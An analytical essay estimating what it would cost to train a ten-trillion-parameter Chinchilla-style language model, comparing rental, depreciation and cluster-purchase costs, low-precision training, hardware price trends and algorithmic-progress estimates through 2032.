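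Epoch AI published that study a week after Patel's article, and its figures imply a much lower price for a 10T Chinchilla. Epoch AI estimated that the final run of Minerva, a version of PaLM, cost $3.27 million. Multiplying this by 5,200, as in the LessWrong calculation for PaLM, gives $17 billion, compared with Patel's $30 billion. Epoch AI counted only the purchase price of the processors, spread over two years, and left out networking, electricity and any cloud company's profit. It recommended treating cloud rents as an upper limit on the true cost.

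Even the purchase price is unclear for a company that designs its own chips. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues made two estimates of what a TPU v4 costs Google. The first was the manufacturing cost, about $2,200, and the second was the price of a GPU with equal performance, about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, roughly $5,200. Google might therefore be able to train a 10T Chinchilla for much less than an Nvidia customer could, depending on how much of the chips' design cost one assigns to the run.

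Cottier and colleagues could check their cost estimates against only two models whose developers had published both the computing resources and the cost. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the logbook lists $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Their rental method gave $1.5 million and their depreciation method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, they inferred a true cost of about $1.2 million, between their rental estimate of $2 million and their depreciation estimate of $0.8 million. The depreciation method was too low both times. They estimate that it is generally accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, so the $12.6 billion figure is rough.

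### Buying the cluster and developing the model

Someone has to buy all the chips before the run can start. Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on $800 million of hardware, twenty times the $40 million they estimated for hardware depreciation and electricity in the final run. Either figure can correctly be called GPT-4's hardware cost.

The cost of the cluster for the 10T Chinchilla depends on how quickly the run has to finish. Finishing in 180 days would take 930,000 B200s, which would cost $75 billion at $81,000 each. Finishing in 90 days would take 1.86 million chips and cost $150 billion. Neither figure includes land or buildings. The run's rental, depreciation and electricity costs are the same in both cases because it uses the same number of chip-hours.

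The cost of the hardware helps explain Patel's 2023 verdict. A 90-day run at 60% utilisation would have needed about nine million A100s. At Cottier and colleagues' 2022 price of $12,500 per chip, with their multipliers for servers and networking, buying the cluster would have cost roughly $230 billion. The $30 billion was the rent for a cluster of that size, which nobody owned at the time.

Renting does not entirely avoid the problem, since the companies that own such clusters want long contracts. If a lab could rent 930,000 chips for $3 an hour each, far below the market price, but had to take them for five years, it would be committing to $122 billion. Most of that would not be a cost of the model, since the lab could use the chips for other work in the four and a half years after training. But the lab would still have to convince the chips' owner, and the owner's lenders, that it could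 pay the full amount.

A lab also spends money on computation outside the final run. It trains smaller models to test its methods, some large runs fail, and it evaluates and adjusts the finished model. Cottier and colleagues used the records of GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM and Meta's general use of its computers to estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Including this extra computation raised the hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million to $90 million. With the same multipliers, the computation to develop a 10T Chinchilla on chips the lab owned would cost $15–50 billion, with a median of $28 billion.

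The upper end of that range seems unlikely. Cottier and colleagues chose a factor of 4 to allow for several large-scale experiments before the final run. A lab that had to pay more than $12 billion for each full-size attempt would have a strong reason to experiment on small models instead.

Researchers and engineers, counting their pay in company shares, accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models from 2020 to 2023 (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Hardware accounted for 47–64% and electricity for 2–6%. Cottier and colleagues warned against applying the staff share to future models, and applying it to the 10T Chinchilla implies implausibly many staff. If computation cost $28 billion and staff made up even 29% of the total, they would cost about $11 billion. At the study's median of $330,000 per person per year, that would pay for 34,000 years of work. OpenAI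 listed 284 contributors to GPT-4, many of them part-time. A thousand people working for two years at that rate would cost $0.66 billion, so even if pay has risen several-fold since, most of the money for a 10T Chinchilla would go on hardware.

The same training run, on the same B200s at 40% utilisation, can therefore have any of these prices:

| What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Depreciation and electricity for the final run | $13 billion |
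| Rent for the final run | $27 billion |
| Depreciation and electricity for the whole development, without staff | $28 billion |
| Buying a cluster that finishes in 180 days | $75 billion |
| Buying a cluster that finishes in 90 days | $150 billion |

Comparing prices from different rows can be very misleading. The $150 billion cluster for the 10T Chinchilla costs 3,750 times as much as GPT-4's $40 million final run, but counting depreciation and electricity for both models, the 10T Chinchilla is about 315 times as expensive.

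## Falling hardware costs

After inflation, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch AI calculates that this makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Another improvement of that size would reduce the rent for the 10T Chinchilla's final run from $27 billion to $0.7 billion.

Part of the improvement comes from smaller transistors, which let engineers fit more arithmetic circuits on the same area of silicon. Engineers also join several pieces of silicon in one package. The B200 contains two, each about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Its package also holds 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 in the H100. This memory sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy, which mainly improves utilisation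 rather than peak speed.

Specialised chips also lower the cost of training. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so AI chips devote much of their area to circuits built for that operation. These circuits are even cheaper when the numbers have fewer bits.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller and uses less energy than one that multiplies 16-bit numbers. By 2025, many labs had moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300, added hardware for 4-bit training. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia lists 8-bit arithmetic as twice as fast as 16-bit on these chips, and 4-bit arithmetic as four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300.

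A 4-bit number in Nvidia's format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these. To represent other values, the chip divides each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. With a scale factor of 0.005, the chip stores it as 6. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2, so the chip treats it as 0.010. A third, 0.001, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

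Nvidia uses several methods to stop these errors from building up. When the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters, it rounds partly at random, so 2.2 becomes 3 one time in five and 2 otherwise, which keeps the average right. For some multiplications, it first mixes the numbers in a block together, which prevents one unusually large number from forcing the others to zero. It also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because most adjustments are too small to show up in 4 bits. About 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the model, stay at higher precision because training failed when Nvidia put every layer into 4 bits.

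Nvidia tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits and comparing it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on programming, with 56.7% against 59.5%, but Nvidia thought this difference might be noise.

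The company then used 4-bit training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a sparse model with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, engineers copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the 16-bit copies. This is good evidence that 4-bit training works for large sparse models, but training a 10T Chinchilla would take about 2,000 times as much computation.

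Smaller experiments give some reason for caution. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared several 4-bit methods on runs of up to a trillion tokens. With the best method, the final loss was about 0.8% higher than with 16-bit training for a sparse model and 1.2% higher for a dense one. When every layer of the dense model was in 4 bits, training broke down, but only after 300 billion tokens. The 10T Chinchilla would train on 216 trillion tokens, about nine times as many as the longest run reported in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), so new problems could appear.

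Even a small increase in loss could matter for such a large model. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, its loss would be 1.84, only 0.026 above the lowest any model could reach. Raising this loss by 0.4% would be as harmful as cutting the training computation to about a quarter, and raising it by 1% would be as harmful as cutting the computation to about a twentieth. Judged by loss alone, 4-bit training might therefore save nothing.

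Test scores suggest that the damage is smaller than that. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia tried switching from 4 to 8 bits late in training, which lowered the loss but produced no lasting gain on any test. A lab could also finish the run in 16 bits, which Nvidia found reduces the gap in loss.

All the prices so far assume 16-bit arithmetic. If 15% of the computation stayed in 16 bits and the rest ran four times as fast, the run would take 36% as long (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) and the rent would fall from $27 billion to about $10 billion. Real savings can be much smaller. For *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model, 4-bit training was only about 20% faster overall than 16-bit training. The same speed-up would cut the rent for the 10T Chinchilla only to $22 billion. Very large models spend more of their time on large matrix multiplications, so they should gain more than this, but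 probably less than the chip's peak speeds suggest.

### Measured trends and a projection to 2032

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The estimate therefore reflects the chips companies bought rather than the best chip available.

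Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. Because growth was so uneven, the average rate depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI's fitted trend has a 90% confidence interval of 36–66% a year. Comparing only the start of 2023 with the end of 2025 gives a 2.5-fold increase, or about 40% a year.

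Most older estimates are lower. An Epoch AI study of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a lower rate still for leading chips, including the price of the server around each chip. Earlier estimates ranged from a tenfold improvement every 4 years over the long run (78% a year) to tenfold every 12 years in a more recent period (21% a year).

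The table applies these rates to the 10T Chinchilla. One column starts from Patel's January 2023 estimate of $30 billion, and the other from the December 2026 rental price of $27 billion. At 49% a year, for example, the price is divided by 1.49 each year, so it falls by a factor of 36 (1.49^9) over the nine years from January 2023.

| Improvement in performance per dollar | Price in January 2032, starting from $30 billion in January 2023 | Price in January 2032, starting from $27 billion in December 2026 |
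|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 4 years (78% a year) | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 49% a year | $0.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 35% a year | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Tenfold every 12 years (21% a year) | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Epoch AI's confidence interval alone gives a range of $0.3–1.9 billion for the earlier starting point. The choice of starting point affects the estimate just as much, because rents in late 2026 were far higher than expected from the trend in chip prices.

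These projections do not include the full benefit of using fewer bits. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no improvement. A lab that switched from 16-bit to 4-bit training could therefore save more than the trend implies. Epoch AI's measure does count part of the GB300's gain from using fewer bits, because the chip is six times as fast at 4-bit as at 16-bit, rather than four times. This probably explains most of its lead over the GB200 in Epoch AI's figures, and a 16-bit run would not benefit from it.

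### Why prices might fall more slowly

Rents have not followed the trend in purchase prices. At that trend's rate of 49% a year, Patel's $30 billion estimate would have fallen to about $6 billion by December 2026. At constant utilisation, the cost actually fell from $43 billion to $27 billion, an improvement of only 13% a year. If that rate continued, the run would still cost $14 billion in 2032.

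The result depends heavily on which month's rents are used, however. At April 2026 rents, the run would cost $15 billion, which implies an improvement of 39% a year since January 2023. The chip shortage then cancelled most of that gain. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its B200 price from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour on 1 October, as 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports. If supply catches up, rents could fall quickly without any advance in technology.

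Memory is a more lasting problem because it now accounts for most of the cost of making an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in each chip at $2,900 and the processor silicon at $900. Most of the rest is the cost of packaging and of chips lost when packaging fails. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Cheaper transistors can therefore reduce only a small part of the cost.

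Memory prices are also rising. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that a 36-gigabyte stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory might go from $600 to $1,300 in 2027. A chip with as much memory as the B200 would then cost about $3,700 more to make. If the chipmaker passed on only the extra cost, a selling price of $30,000–40,000 would rise by around 10%. To keep a 75% gross margin, the chipmaker would have to raise the price by about $15,000.

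Nvidia's customers are already paying part of the rise in memory costs. Nvidia has reportedly warned its biggest customers of 15% price increases on AI servers, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* links to memory costs. According to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices. The market researcher TrendForce, in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), expects memory and storage chips to take 68% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026.

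The memory shortage may last for several years. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that buyers are signing three- to five-year contracts. But memory makers usually respond to high prices by building factories, and gluts have often followed shortages, so memory could be much cheaper by 2032.

Chipmakers' profits leave more room for prices to fall. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia makes a gross margin of about 80% on a B200 sold at those prices. If competition cut that to 50%, the chip would sell for $12,800. From a current price of $35,000, that drop would equal about two and a half years of progress at 49% a year, though it could happen only once. There is little sign of such a margin cut so far. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. It forecast 71–72% for the next quarter, according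 to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), but that decline reflects higher memory prices rather than lower chip prices.

The 49% trend also covers only the chips, which were 44% of the hardware and electricity cost of the models Cottier and colleagues studied. Servers, networks, cooling and buildings may not get cheaper at the same rate. If chips improved by 49% a year but everything else by only 21%, Patel's $30 billion would fall to $3.4 billion by 2032 instead of $0.8 billion.

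Electricity would become a larger share of the cost. On B200s, the run would use about $0.7 billion of electricity, nearly as much as the whole projected price for 2032. The Epoch AI study of 47 chips found that energy efficiency doubles every three years, which would cut the electricity bill to about $0.2 billion by 2032 if power prices stayed the same.

Physical limits make some past gains hard to repeat. Two more halvings would take number formats from 4 bits to a single bit, so there is little left to gain there. The pieces of silicon in a B200 are already about as large as they can be, so a more powerful package needs either smaller transistors or more silicon, which costs more. Epoch AI also expects the shortage of factory capacity for the most advanced processes to worsen as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to one of them. The Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for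 erasing a bit, is a more distant obstacle because, by a rough estimate, chips still use about a thousand times that much.

### What specialised chips have done to prices

No start-up has released a chip that makes the 10T Chinchilla feasible, and only months remain in the asker's five-year period. Google and Amazon have had more effect on the cost of computation. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are cheap for the companies themselves, but they have not yet made computation cheap across the market.

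Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 compare the performance per dollar of several chips with that of an H100:

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.8 | Selling price |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.3 | Selling price |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.4 | Cost to Amazon |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.9 | Cost to Google |

The last column explains most of the difference. Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google and Amazon pay only their manufacturing partners. If the GB200's processor were priced at the B200's production cost of $6,400, it would score between 8 and 11, higher than either rival. This comparison favors Nvidia because it omits the suppliers' profits that Google has to pay, but it suggests that Google and Amazon save money mainly by avoiding Nvidia's margin.

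A company training on its own chips gets that saving. If Google's chips gave 3.3 times the GB200's performance per dollar and the rest of the cluster cost the same, depreciation and electricity for the 10T Chinchilla would fall from $12.6 billion to about $8.5 billion.

Other companies benefit less, because Google adds its own profit when it rents or sells the chips. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, claimed that TPUs deliver 2.7 times the performance per dollar in training, but did not name the chip he was comparing them with, according to 정 (2026), in *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. An outside test by SemiAnalysis found a smaller advantage of up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 when running a finished model, according to Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*. If the full 50% applied to training, the $27 billion run would cost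 $18 billion.

Google became a serious rival to Nvidia as a seller only in 2026, when it began selling TPUs as hardware (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). In October 2026, Parekh reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs and that about $400 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments were tied to them. Customers of that size could eventually force Nvidia to accept lower margins. In the last quarter of 2025, however, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 made up about 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data.

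Epoch AI's data does not cover Groq and Cerebras, two of the best-known start-ups, so there is no comparable figure for their chips. Any advantage they have has not been large enough to stop rental prices from rising. Nvidia has also adopted much of what made specialised chips attractive, including dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication and short number formats, so the measured trend already includes many of the gains from specialisation.

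The asker's range went up to 100 trillion parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, training a model of that size takes 100 times as much computation as training the 10T version, and renting B200s to do it in December 2026 would have cost about $2.7 trillion.

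## Better algorithms and the cost of an equivalent model

Training the 10T Chinchilla will always take about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its definition fixes ten trillion parameters and about 216 trillion tokens. But better algorithms let a lab match its performance with a different model that takes less computation to train.

Some software lowers the cost of training the ten-trillion-parameter model itself. FlashAttention, for example, compares the tokens in a passage while moving less data in and out of memory. It saves time without changing the number of operations the 6ND formula counts, so it raises utilisation. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% would cut the rent for the final run from $27 billion to $18 billion. Even at 100%, which no real run achieves, the rent would be $11 billion.

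People were afraid of what a 10T Chinchilla could do, and for that worry an equivalent model matters more than the 10T Chinchilla itself. But the cost of an equivalent model depends on what counts as equivalent.

### Matching in loss and matching in usefulness

Two models match in loss if they predict the same text equally well on average, and in usefulness if they are equally good at tasks people give them, such as answering exam questions or fixing software.

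There are good reasons to start with loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques draw on abilities a model gained by learning to predict a very large body of text. He wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure of progress. Test scores also improve predictably with computation if the method stays the same. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a simple power law links the training budget to accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

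Loss and usefulness can diverge when a lab changes what it does after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many labs now follow it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models learn in this way to write out long workings before they answer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 scaling law, who is now at Anthropic.)

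In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts progress on that index at 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. At that rate, the 22-point gap would be more than three years of progress.

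The same thing happens in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Its author, Ivanov, measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on recent text, then fitted a formula that predicts the capability score from that loss and the release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

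*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models improves performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. On that basis, a reasoning model pretrained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP could be as useful as a plain 10T Chinchilla, and renting the chips for its pretraining would cost $2.7 billion. But it would be more expensive to use, because reasoning models generate much more text for each answer.

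The comparison also assumes that the 10T Chinchilla doesn't get the same extra training. That assumption fits the 2022 question, which was about a GPT-3-like model. But a company that had spent $27 billion on pretraining would surely add reinforcement learning, and the smaller model would then fall behind again.

The benefit of reasoning also varies by task. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A model could therefore match a 10T Chinchilla in mathematics and still be worse at unfamiliar tasks.

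### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

A new method that reaches the same loss as an old one with half the computation is twice as efficient. A training run's effective compute is the amount of computation the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses methods 100 times as efficient as those of 2022 has an effective compute of 10²⁸ FLOP in 2022 terms.

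The best-known estimate of the trend comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231. The results were losses on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text that researchers have used for decades.

Ho and colleagues started from DeepMind's loss formula and replaced the real numbers of parameters and tokens with effective ones, which grow every year:

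N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which algorithms get better at using parameters and tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the two rates add to give the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective tokens every 12. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8 over 24 months, so it doubles every 8 months.

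Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate comes from their preferred version of the formula. They compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

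The interval is wide partly because labs adopted better algorithms and larger computers at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The data also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. Extended over 2014–2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in computation, but the data don't directly show a saving of even 10,000-fold.

### Applying the eight-month rate

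December 2026 is 56 months after April 2022, just after DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper. If the required compute halves every eight months, it halves seven times in that period, falling by a factor of 128 from 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Using the more exact halving time of 8.4 months, the factor is 102 and the requirement is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting the chips for such a run in late 2026 would cost about $270 million.

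Labs can already train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first as Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

This does not mean that Grok-3 matched a 10T Chinchilla. By February 2025, algorithms had had only 34 months to improve, which gives a 17-fold saving at the same rate. A match would still have taken about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that Grok-3 was the first to pass. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year, while the computation needed for a match falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. Together, they would close an eightfold gap in about ten months, around the end of 2025.

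The result varies widely across the confidence interval. A halving every 4.5 months would reduce the compute requirement to 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the rental cost to $5 million, while a halving every 14.3 months would reduce them only to 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $1.8 billion.

If the central rate held until January 2032, the requirement would fall to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, only slightly more than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues warn against this kind of conclusion, saying their work provides no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models perform like much larger ones.

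### Savings that the 10T Chinchilla already includes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the measured gains by training small models with and without particular improvements, such as better ways of marking a token's position in the text. Most of these improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but together the improvements made it only 7.9 times as efficient.

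The older design was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares tokens directly with one another. GPT-3 and Chinchilla are both transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of both types, the largest with 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage increased with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one.

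Extending this pattern to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown of the progress since 2012:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| The 2020 scaling advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All three together | About 3,360 |

A 10T Chinchilla would already use the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so a lab can't reduce its cost by adopting either. That leaves only the factor of 2.6 from other improvements, some of which are older than Chinchilla.

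Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical series of ever-larger sparse transformers to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year. Compared with a dense transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so its yearly progress is zero. The 10T Chinchilla is a dense transformer, so by this comparison, matching it would still take 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and about $13 billion in rent.

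The Chinchilla rule on its own causes a much smaller error. Ho and colleagues calculate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time, which is one or two of the roughly 14 halvings they infer for 2014–2023. Excluding those halvings raises the halving time from 8.4 months to between 9.0 and 9.8, and the compute needed for the equivalent model from 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.8–2.4 × 10²⁶.

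The correlation between larger budgets and better algorithms could matter more. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for it might cut measured progress by about a factor of ten. The halving time would then be about 11 months, and the requirement would be 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The twofold saving is probably too pessimistic. It leaves out better training text and better tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Drawing on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of up to three for better text and 1.68 for better tokenisers, though they consider both figures highly uncertain. Combined with the twofold saving, these would give a saving of up to tenfold. Their study also covers inventions only up to 2023, and an improvement that helps mainly at large scale might not show up in models with 29 million parameters.

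The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) found faster progress in an experiment that started from transformers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they combined training methods published between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from different years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, so they measured usefulness rather than loss. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

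The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give a factor of about 44 in six years, or a halving every 13 months. At that rate, the saving from April 2022 to December 2026 is 19-fold.

The gain from better text may be smaller for large models because they can absorb nearly everything. A small model has little capacity, so it learns more if researchers remove poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which the model has to go through many times. Patel and Han think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs workable. This would help a lab train the actual 10T model, but a saving measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not capture that benefit.

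These are the resulting estimates for an equivalent model in December 2026. The rents use the same price for computation as the $27 billion estimate for the literal model.

| Basis | Saving since April 2022 | FLOP needed | Rent for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5,600-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 102-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | $270 million |
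| Patel and Han | 19-fold | 7 × 10²⁶ | $1.4 billion |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 15-fold | 9 × 10²⁶ | $1.8 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with better text and tokenisers | 10-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | $2.7 billion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, sparsity only | 2-fold | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | $13 billion |

The most believable saving is 10- to 100-fold, which would bring the cost of an equivalent model to roughly $0.3–3 billion. The fastest estimate relies on a rate that includes the change from LSTMs to transformers, and the twofold estimate assumes that only sparsity has helped. None of the experiments came near the scale of a 10T Chinchilla, so even the 10- to 100-fold range could be wrong.

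### The loss record that OpenAI published in 2026

All of these estimates rely on public models. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). The losses were measured on code from the company's own software, before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

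The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss 0.13 lower for the 10T model than for Chinchilla. At the later rate, OpenAI's loss would fall that far in ten months. But losses on different kinds of text are not comparable, and code is usually more predictable than prose, so the record is not enough to tell whether OpenAI has already matched a 10T Chinchilla.

The record also can't show how much of the improvement came from algorithms, because a lab can reduce loss by spending more as well as by finding better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

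The loss formula suggests that the slow years before 2026 were the unusual ones. When a lab multiplies its effective compute by the same factor every year, the loss falls by slightly less each year. To make the loss fall seven times as fast, the lab would have to raise that factor to at least the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fivefold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow nearly 80,000-fold a year from then on. It is much more likely that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly advanced for some time.

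The chart supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started to improve with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing capacity it already had. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

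The shape of the curve may also be partly due to measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects such an error, that OpenAI admits its test data is small, and that the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models also train on more code, which could improve their scores on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts the curve is an artefact, and Ivanov found that the choice between code and web text made little difference for open models.

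Progress in usefulness did not speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the price of an equally useful model is falling.

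The pace could still increase. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Estimates from 2012–2023 would then understate the pace up to 2032.

### The prediction of a small multiple of GPT-3's cost

One person who replied in 2022 predicted that a model with the abilities people expected of a 10T Chinchilla would cost at most a small multiple of what GPT-3 cost. The $2 million Meta logged for OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-3's cost. If a small multiple means up to ten, the predicted limit is about $20 million.

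The prediction cannot be tested exactly because nobody in the discussion specified the expected abilities. GPT-4 is an early candidate for a model that has them. By Cottier and colleagues' depreciation method, its final training run cost about $40 million, 57 times the $0.7 million for OPT-175B. Grok-3 is a later candidate. Its training took more than 300 times as much computation as GPT-3's, and that much computation would cost over $200 million at late-2026 rental prices, at least 100 times the cost of OPT-175B.

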